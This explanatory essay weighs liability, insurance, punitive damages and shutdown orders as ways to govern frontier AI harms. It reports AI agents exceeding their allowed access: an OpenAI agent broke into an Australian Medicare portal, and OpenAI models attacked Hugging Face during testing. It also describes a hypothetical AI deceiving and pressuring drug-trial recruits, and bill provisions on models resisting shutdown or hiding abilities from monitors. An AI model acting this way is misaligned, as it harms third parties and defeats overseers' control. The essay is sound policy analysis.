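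Congress has passed no general law on who pays when AI causes harm, so American claims depend mainly on state tort law. In the best-known case, filed in Florida, a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge let her product liability claim proceed because the chatbot app could count as a product and the claim concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The case settled before a jury decided whether the design was defective, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling. OpenAI has also faced lawsuits over suicides, including one filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager.

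The widow's suit against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting raises a different issue, because she says ChatGPT helped a human attacker. A company can usually escape liability if it could not have foreseen someone's misuse of its product. Public warnings about misuse make that defence harder for AI developers, but van der Merwe and his co-authors expect states to disagree, as they have on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. None of these suits involves an agent that attacked a stranger's computers when nobody wanted it to. Eastland reports few precedents for deciding who would pay in such a case.

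Several members of Congress want to settle that question. In early October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. It would cover both the companies that develop agents and those that operate them, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities, so the haulier might still lose a case against a careful developer. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that even this bill put Hawley at odds with the White House and much of his party.

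Representative Lori Trahan proposed a stricter rule on 7 October in a discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, which would spare the haulier the hardest part of a negligence claim. Weil wants something close to this, but Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act and does not treat her proposal as a replacement for regulation.

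The draft SAFE AI Act would allow models to be blocked and would also impose liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties, which describes the haulier's case almost exactly. The Senate draft from September included a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing legislation to require independent testing and address liability.

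The European Union has gone further with product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

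The directive would not help the haulier, however. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover property used exclusively for business or data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face would have the same problem, and a second one because OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they attacked it.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped both companies. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence claims easier for individuals and businesses. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Incidents involving agents have since revived calls for such a law, and Jahangir (2026),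 in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate now includes harm that a system causes during testing, before it goes on sale.

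## Can the threat of paying afterwards prevent irreversible or very large harm?

The haulier in the last example lost $400,000, which a large AI developer could easily pay. If developers expected to pay for every break-in like this, they would have a good reason to prevent them. The threat of having to pay is much weaker when the harm could exceed everything the developer owns, or when nobody could bring the claim to court.

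In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four things that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for all of it, whether victims might fail to sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought governments had mostly chosen sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents largely to the courts and directly restricting activities that seriously threatened health or the environment.

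Frontier AI belongs in both groups. An agent that corrupts a booking database causes something like an ordinary accident, but a model that helps someone start a pandemic is closer to the hazards that governments regulate directly.

### Knowledge, cost and the chance of a lawsuit

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumed that a regulator knows the range of risks companies pose but not how risky each company is, so it has to set one standard for everyone, suited to the average risk. The safer companies then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company chooses its precautions using what it knows about its own risk. Weil favours liability for AI partly for this reason.

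The assumption of a single standard fits frontier AI badly, because there are only about five frontier labs and officials could study each one. Developers may also misjudge their own risks. Shavell extended his model to dangers that the regulator understands better than the companies do, and found that companies that underestimate such a danger take even less care. With AI, for example, an intelligence agency might know that a terrorist group was seeking help with a particular pathogen. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, argues that the possible harms of AI are too unpredictable for liability to make developers take full account of them.

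Liability is cheaper to run than an approval system when harm is rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas an approval agency has to review harmless models too. Lawsuits are expensive once they start, though. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. With only a few frontier models to review each year, reviewers' salaries matter little compared with the harm that review might prevent. The losses from delaying useful models could be much larger than those salaries.

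Victims are less likely to sue when harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, and AI can cause both kinds of harm. If a criminal used a model to steal $20 from each of a million people, the total loss would be $20 million, but no victim would find it worth hiring a lawyer. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it, which can help trace harm, but a developer that has published its model's weights usually has no such records.

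### What a company expects to pay

A judgment-proof company is one that could not pay the damages a court would award. Its expected payment for a possible disaster is:

expected payment = p × min(H, A)

Here p is the probability of the disaster, H is the harm in dollars and A is the value of the assets a court could take. The company would pay min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because it cannot pay more than it has. If H is smaller than A, the company's expected payment equals the expected harm. If H is larger, other people bear the harm beyond A.

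Suppose a developer's new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. US government agencies generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million when assessing regulations, so a million deaths would amount to at least $10 trillion. The developer has $100 billion that a court could take. It could halve the risk by spending $50 million on a precaution.

| | Society as a whole | The developer |
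|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $5 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $500 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $50 million | $50 million |

The precaution benefits society by ten times what it costs, but a developer interested only in money would reject it. This holds even if the developer knows the exact risk, the law imposes strict liability and a lawsuit is certain. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $1 trillion in assets.

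The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of p. But whatever p is, this developer counts only 1% of the benefit of reducing the risk, because its assets are 1% of the possible harm.

The developer also has no financial reason to limit a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Suppose an emergency system costing $1 million would reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $200 billion. Society's expected loss would fall by $980 million, but the developer would lose its whole $100 billion in either case.

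Negligence can sometimes give a company in this position more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose the same precaution cost $8 million. Under strict liability the developer would still reject it, because it would save only $5 million. Under negligence, buying the precaution could free the developer from all liability, so it would spend $8 million to avoid an expected payment of $10 million. But it would do so only if it expected a court to decide that a careful company would have bought the precaution. Weil's doubts about how closely courts examine AI companies therefore still matter, but so does the fact that strict liability, which he prefers, is weaker when the developer cannot pay.

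*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, reports that studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. Pollution is a reasonable comparison because cleaning it up can also cost far more than the polluter owns, but we cannot infer from it how much less careful an AI developer would be.

A developer's stock-market value is a poor guide to how much it could pay the victims of a catastrophe. Much of that value comes from profits that investors expect in future, and these could disappear after the catastrophe. Some lenders would have a claim on the company's property ahead of the victims, and shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested.

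Shavell concluded in 1983 that liability is enough by itself only if companies can always pay and victims always sue. If those conditions hold only partly, combining liability with a minimum safety standard works best. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than it requires. But if companies expect to pay for very little of the harm, none of them will go beyond the standard, and liability adds nothing to regulation. By this reasoning, liability alone might be enough to make a developer prevent small break-ins, while regulation might be needed to make the same developer prevent a pandemic.

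### Harm beyond any fund

Some harm could be repaired if anyone had enough money. If an AI-assisted attack on power grids cost businesses $500 billion, money could make up for most of their losses, but the developer in the example could pay only a fifth of the total. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost more than the US federal government spends in a year, so even the government would struggle to compensate everyone.

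Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and cost more than any plausible insurance policy would cover. Although he wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, he concedes that direct liability is ineffective against risks of this size.

Smaller companies reach this limit sooner. A start-up with $50 million would be unable to pay in full for harm that a large developer could pay for many times over, and it might be using an open model almost as capable as the large developer's. A wealthy company could also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, since courts only sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Liability therefore puts the most pressure on companies that keep their dangerous work and their money in the same legal entity.

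### Harm that money cannot repair

The prospect of paying damages can prevent deaths, even though payment cannot reverse them. If a model killed 100 people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the developer would owe $1 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay in full, so it would have a reason beforehand to buy any precaution worth its cost. Irreversible harm defeats deterrence only if courts undervalue the harm or the company cannot pay.

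Courts often undervalue human life. Damages for a death in the United States depend heavily on the victim's expected earnings, so the death of a child or a retired person may cost a company relatively little. Judges and juries also have to value a life without the kind of market price they could consult for a wrecked car.

Even when deterrence works well, some accidents still happen, and these are permanent. The threat of damages might stop 99 developers in 100 from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If the other one published them, a court judgment against it would not get the copies back.

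Strict liability also raises a moral objection, because it lets a company impose a risk of death on strangers if it is willing to pay damages afterwards. Someone who thinks payment should not entitle a company to impose that risk will want an authority that can refuse permission, even if damages would deter most companies equally well.

### Harm that leaves no working court

Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might disrupt society so badly that the courts stopped working. Shavell's version of the formula allows for this by including q, the probability that someone sues after the harm:

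expected payment = p × q × min(H, A)

If no court survives, q is zero and so is the expected payment, however rich the company is. The developer in the example expects to pay $10 million if its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people while the courts survive, but nothing if the model has the same chance of killing everyone. Judge Warren reasoned similarly about nuclear war in the *Progressive* case.

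Courts that still function may also be unable to make a developer pay. Weil notes that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in their country. Governments are generally immune from lawsuits unless they consent to them, and Weil adds that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial penalties. Tort law would therefore do little to deter a government that built its own frontier model.

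Legislators can remove liability too. In 2005 Congress protected gun manufacturers and dealers from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. An AI company might reasonably expect similar help after a disaster, particularly if much of the economy depended on its models.

### Harm discovered late or never traced

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was doing a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The agent made the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

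Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face incident in July. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Four days later the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, and on 22 September it first asked OpenAI for details. Bot Mutiny says OpenAI's agent reached four government systems in all.

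The public learned of the breach from a speech by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at the United Nations. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that he called the incident unacceptable but considered its direct effects minor. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a full account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays within the Australian government too.

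For about eight weeks, neither the victim nor the company knew what had happened. Shavell argues that liability has an advantage when victims naturally notice harm and what caused it. In this case, the victim learned of the harm from the company responsible, which had searched its records only because of a different attack. A less careful company might have kept no useful records, and a less honest one might have said nothing. Liability can discourage companies from reporting a breach, because the report gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit.

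The incident is also a problem for people who favour approval before release. OpenAI found it among training and evaluation activity, so the agent was probably not a product that customers were using. A rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late. An inspector inside the company might have noticed the breach sooner, though OpenAI's own staff had missed it.

Other harm may never lead to a lawsuit. Investigators could identify the person who released a pathogen without learning which model had helped design it, particularly if that person had downloaded the weights and deleted the files. If the damage took years to appear, the deadline for suing might have passed or the company might have closed. Locke wanted every book to carry the name of someone who would answer for it, which a recipe copied from a chatbot may lack.

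### Would prison or a ruined reputation be enough?

A developer has to fear criminal punishment as well as damages. Shavell lists criminal liability among the possible responses to the judgment-proof problem, because someone with too little money to pay for a disaster can still go to prison. English courts used the same threat against authors such as Defoe.

Criminal penalties therefore help when the harm exceeds what any fund could pay, or when money cannot repair it and civil courts undervalue it. They have no effect if no court survives to impose them or nobody traces the crime. They are also limited in severity, so an executive who expects a life sentence for causing a thousand deaths faces no greater penalty for causing a million. Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, which would be hard to prove if a model did something that nobody at the company had wanted.

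A severe sentence may not deter much if conviction is unlikely. Even the execution of John Matthews did not stop hostile pamphlets, partly because ministers prosecuted so few of them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes whether to make penalties more certain or more severe among the basic decisions in designing AI laws.

Reputation can matter more than damages to a company whose value depends on future customers. Suppose a court could take only $100 billion from the developer in the example, but the company is worth $1.5 trillion to its shareholders and the catastrophe would destroy all of that value. The company's expected loss is $150 million. Halving the risk would save it $75 million, so it would buy the $50 million precaution. It would still reject a precaution costing $100 million, even though halving the risk would be worth $500 million to society.

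A company's reputation can suffer without a court ruling, so the fear of that damage could influence a company that expected the courts to be closed or Congress to protect it. Reputational damage also adds to what a company stands to lose when the harm exceeds its assets. But it cannot punish a company for causing human extinction, and it happens only if people find out what the company did. OpenAI's reputation in Australia was unharmed throughout the summer of 2026 because nobody there knew about the breach.

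### Would developers be careful to save themselves?

The people who build a model would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Their wish to survive is the only one of these pressures that still applies when nobody would be left to sue, prosecute or boycott the company.

Employees' own interest in surviving may give a company less reason to take precautions than it seems. If a life is valued at $10 million, halving a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $500 to each person. For a company with 5,000 employees, that would justify spending $2.5 million on the precaution, not $50 million. Most of the people at risk work elsewhere and have no vote on the company's budget.

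Developers may also care about their families and everyone else, so this calculation probably understates their motives for caution. Weil notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies have kept building more powerful models, perhaps because their leaders believe a more careless rival would otherwise build them first. If a company expects a rival to release something equally dangerous, holding back does little to protect its own staff, so the fear of dying gives them less reason to slow down.

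Self-preservation offers much less protection against smaller disasters. A catastrophe that killed a million people on another continent might harm nobody at the company, and an unnoticed theft would not frighten anyone. An executive who believed that the model was safe would not be afraid either.

### Does approval fail for the same reasons?

An agency that does not recognise a danger will approve the model that creates it. Weil argues that no regulator could write rules that ensure the safety of frontier AI, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. *Certified Safe* treats much the same problem, the unpredictability of AI's harms, as a reason to doubt liability instead.

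This reply shows that approval may be no better than liability when neither officials nor developers have imagined the danger. It does not fix any of liability's four failures. A company would still be unable to pay, and a court that no longer existed still could not award damages.

Many of the dangers under discussion are easier to imagine than that. The American government already has a test for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and such a test can be useful even if it misses most dangerous models. If an agency stopped one in ten of the models that would otherwise cause the $10 trillion catastrophe, it would reduce the expected harm from each release by $100 million, ten times the developer's expected payment. For this to be worthwhile, the benefits lost by blocking safe models would have to be smaller than that reduction.

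Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that officials have missed, and the reason is strong when the developer could pay for the harm. But a developer can't lose more than its assets. If a catastrophe would cause a hundred times that much damage, the developer has a financial reason to spend only a hundredth of what the search is worth to society.

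## Can insurance, punitive damages or recall orders make up for what liability misses?

The developer in the last example expected to lose only $10 million from a catastrophe with an expected cost of $1 billion, because a court could take only what the company owned. The other $990 million of expected harm would fall on other people. Gabriel Weil wants courts to collect that money early, by adding punitive damages when a company's models cause a smaller, related accident. Other proposals would make developers buy insurance, or let the government order a company to switch off a dangerous model.

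### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky new drug. When it struggles to find volunteers honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and some suffer serious side effects. Weil thinks the company was lucky, because a more cunning system with the same fault might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. When the patients sue, he would make the company pay both for their injuries and for the larger disaster it risked by using the system.

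Suppose the developer's model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident of this kind. To raise the developer's expected payment by the missing $990 million, a court would have to add $99 billion to the ordinary damages, since 1% of $99 billion is $990 million. If the smaller accident is more likely, the added amount can be lower.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Extra award needed | Can a developer with $100 billion pay it? |
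|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9.9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $99 billion | Only if the ordinary damages are $1 billion or less |
| 1 in 1,000 | $990 billion | No |

At 1 in 10, the scheme does what Weil wants. The developer expects to pay for all $1 billion of expected harm, so halving the risk of catastrophe would save it $500 million, provided juries took the lower risk into account. It would then buy the $50 million precaution it rejected before.

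Punitive damages can therefore deal with harm that exceeds a company's assets. They can also deal with harm that would leave no working court, because the company pays while the courts are still open. But the sums soon become unmanageable. Weil gives the example of a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, and counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the expected harm is $80 billion. If the related smaller accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the award would have to be $800 billion.

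A real model might cause many accidents of different kinds, so Weil divides the total among the victims:

award = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is all the ordinary damages expected from the model. If the haulier's $400,000 were one hundredth of CT, its share of $990 million would be $9.9 million. The last fraction adjusts that share for how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is how much precautions against this kind of accident reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average for all the model's accidents. A break-in by a disobedient agent would probably lead to a larger award than a billing error that did the same damage.

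### Would there be enough warnings?

The proposal depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company can insure. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he put that sum at around $10 billion under current policies, so the scheme could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe. With only ten warnings per catastrophe, it could cover $100 billion. If warnings are rare, he accepts that governments may need to consider FDA-style approval as a backstop.

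The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a warning of roughly this kind, but we cannot tell from a handful of incidents how many warnings to expect before a catastrophe. Some dangers might come with no warning, since a terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen could succeed at the first attempt.

Companies might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledged this risk when he replied to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of his proposal. His formula gives some protection, because halving the chance of small accidents would double the award for each one. The protection fails once the award exceeds the company's assets. If the developer used a filter that only suppressed visible misbehaviour, and this cut the chance of the smaller accident from 1 in 10 to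 1 in 1,000, its expected extra payment would fall from $990 million to at most $100 million, even if the catastrophe were as likely as before.

The scheme could also leave more harm undiscovered. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, though slowly, when it had little reason to expect a large damages award. A company that might owe $9.9 billion if it reported a small accident would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

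### Would courts make such awards?

A jury would first have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened. Weil suggests that experts could test whether the model was capable of each route to catastrophe and how likely it was to take it. The jury would then use the estimate a reasonable company should have made when it deployed the model, without hindsight. He told AXRP that juries need not be accurate as long as they do not err consistently in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. But bankruptcy would lower the average they expect to pay, because a company could not pay all of an award that was far too high, and nothing would make up for one that was too low.

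The law is a more immediate obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a risk that did not materialise. He thinks courts can change both rules but that legislatures are more likely to.

A statute could not remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that awards ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, an extra $9.9 billion would be 99 times that amount. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. The jury may still consider harm or danger to those people when deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was. Weil's awards would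 go beyond that, because most of the money would be for endangering people outside the lawsuit.

Congress might have more success with a civil penalty that the company pays to the government. But a penalty based on an official estimate of risk would be more like a tax than a lawsuit, and Weil preferred liability to a tax because he expected the risk to be hard to price.

### When does an insurer become a licenser?

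Compulsory insurance would help most with companies too small to pay for the harm they might cause. A start-up with $50 million could not pay a $1 billion judgment, but its insurer could. Insurance could also restrain a developer that underestimated its own risk, because the premium would be a definite cost now instead of a possible one later.

Under Weil's version, the required amount of cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a company would need a policy for training as well as for release. Before selling a policy, an insurer might ask for test results, require certain safeguards and insist on inspections. It could also refuse to pay later if the company had broken the terms. Cyber insurers already require some customers to use multi-factor authentication. A company can normally avoid such conditions by going without insurance, but if the law forbids release without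 it, the company must meet an insurer's conditions before it can release a model.

If insurance were compulsory, a developer that every insurer turned down would be in the same position as one refused a licence, although this would not strictly be licensing because no official would decide. An insurer would lose premiums by refusing a safe model, whereas Emerson's censor had no comparable reason to say yes. But private insurers do not usually have to publish their standards or hear appeals, and the 1662 Act had similar faults. The sureties for a printer's bond were in a similar position to an insurer, because they lost money if he broke the rules.

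Insurance can make a company more careless because the insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more and leaving part of each loss uninsured. Insurance makes an industry safer overall only if those controls outweigh the carelessness.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) expects insurers to help reduce catastrophic AI risks. His later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends requiring only the few leading developers to insure, each with at least $2 billion of cover, and only against specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to question the parent's plans. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer that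 could benefit from such a requirement, although his research had other funding.

Trout himself estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance, which is 0.2% of the $10 trillion catastrophe. Insurance would therefore do little to make the largest developers able to pay for such damage. He hopes instead that a specialist insurer would counter their overconfidence and their race with one another, and would fund safety research that benefits them all.

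Trout's historical evidence on whether insurers could judge the danger is mixed. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was one in 20,000 years. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers usually charge extra when they are uncertain, so some of their apparent accuracy may have been caution. They did much worse with terrorism, which many American policies covered at no extra charge until the attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price dangers well only when they have recognised them, a limitation that also applies to an agency that approves models.

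### What does nuclear power show?

Nuclear power is the best test of compulsory insurance against catastrophe. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act makes a reactor's owner responsible for all damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, removes most of the owner's legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of funding that cover the damage.

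| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the damaged plant | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money | Not fixed |

Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and they pay no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. Victims might wait over six years for the full amount. No accident has exhausted the first layer, so owners have never had to pay into the second.

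The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can compensate people quickly after a modest accident.

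A larger nuclear accident could cause more damage than the liability limit covers. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion, with any further payment left to Congress.

Critics call the limit a subsidy because reactor owners escape part of the cost of the worst accidents. Weil opposes copying it for AI because he wants liability to prevent catastrophes, not just to compensate victims. The earlier example supports him, since a $16.3 billion limit would cut the developer's expected payment from $10 million to about $1.6 million. Trout would set the limit well above what developers could pay, and he mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which more liability would probably not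 make them more careful. A limit that high would avoid weakening the developer's incentives, but it would not strengthen them much either, because insurers could not supply the other $100 billion.

The second layer may be more useful to copy. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly pay the damages that one of them could not, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Each developer would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but also an excuse to police them, as the Stationers' Company once did with its competitors. Even together, six developers with $100 billion each could pay only 6% of a $10 trillion loss.

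Reactors need a licence as well as insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses their construction and operation, and the insurers send their own engineers to inspect them. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings of individual plants tend to agree with the NRC's reports. The insurers may have been good judges of safety, or they and the NRC may have been looking at the same evidence. Because the reactors were licensed as well as insured, the record cannot show how safe the industry would have been with insurance alone.

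Even the industry's private regulation has relied partly on the NRC. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry runs, once got two senior executives at an electricity company dismissed by sending the warnings they had ignored to the company's board and to the NRC. Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation, and his best precedent does not show that it can.

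An insurable accident is also easier to define for nuclear power than for AI, because a release of radiation can be measured. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If a criminal used a model to plan an attack on a power station, for example, an insurer might argue that the policy covered the model's own behaviour, not the criminal's.

### Could developers buy the insurance?

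In 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks. In August insurers were preparing to exclude these risks from coverage (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes (Lucas 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Most insurers still didn't mention AI in their policies, and Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes over claims.

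Those policies mainly concern ordinary losses. Catastrophes are harder to insure, because existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and war-like acts. After talking to insurers, Trout thought a few might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the insured amount. Cover of $500 million would then cost $30 million to $50 million a year, whereas the owner of a site with one nuclear reactor pays about $1.1 million for the same amount.

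Trout expects the insurance market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make insurance companies offer joint cover if the developers do not. Without such an arrangement, a law requiring $2 billion of cover could effectively ban new frontier models, even if Congress had not intended to.

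When it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Some businesses see an opportunity in the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor its customers' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would supervise agents while they worked, which is more than any licenser did after approving a book. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the government to help build such a market because he thinks insurance would speed up the use of AI. Weil's aim is different,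 and the two could conflict when an insurer has to decide whether to refuse to cover a dangerous model.

### Switching a model off

An emergency order can limit the harm from a model already in use, including harm too large for any company to pay for, though it does not make anyone pay. It works only if officials find out in time. When an agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, nobody noticed for eight weeks, so nobody could have ordered OpenAI to stop it during that time.

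Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company could face a fine of up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The bill would apply to companies that:

- run a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a system that includes one
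- offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Others require no injury, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down or hiding its abilities from a monitoring system. The government could therefore sometimes act before there was any harm for a court to compensate.

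Lieu and Moran introduced the bill within days of the news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. One of the models was also unreleased, so OpenAI was not yet offering it to anyone. The government could reply that the models had broken out of their testing environment, but it would be better to clarify the definition beforehand than to argue about it during an emergency.

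A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. *Freedman* required film censors to go to court, whereas this bill would leave that to the company. Putting that burden on the company is easier to defend when a model has started attacking computers than when officials merely distrust it.

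Recall orders can work when a model runs on its developer's servers, because every user depends on the developer to keep it running, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed. Switching off a widely used model could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on it. Under the bill, officials must consider that risk and whether to require companies to be able to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version.

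Such an order would not work on published weights, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. The bill gives the government no power over those copies, and it might not cover a developer that only published weights. A large cloud company that offered the same model as a service could be ordered to stop. That would make the model less convenient to use, but it would not affect someone who already had the files and a suitable computer.

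Homeland Security would update the bill's definitions every year and could consider how companies release their weights, which might bring more publishers of weights under the law. But an order could keep the public from getting dangerous weights only if it came before the developer published them.

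## How far does the comparison between the press after 1695 and AI hold?

After 1695 an English printer could publish without permission and be held legally responsible later, and an American AI company can lawfully do much the same with a model. Beyond that, the resemblance varies a good deal, depending on whom the law protects, what counts as harm, who can be made to pay and whether anyone can withdraw a text or model after its release.

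### Whom did the law protect?

The offence of seditious libel protected the government, as did the *Sedition Act 1661*, which barred from public office anyone who maliciously published words to stir up "hatred or dislike" of the king or the established government. For offences short of treason, a case under the Act required an order from the king or his council. The party claiming injury therefore decided whether there would be a prosecution.

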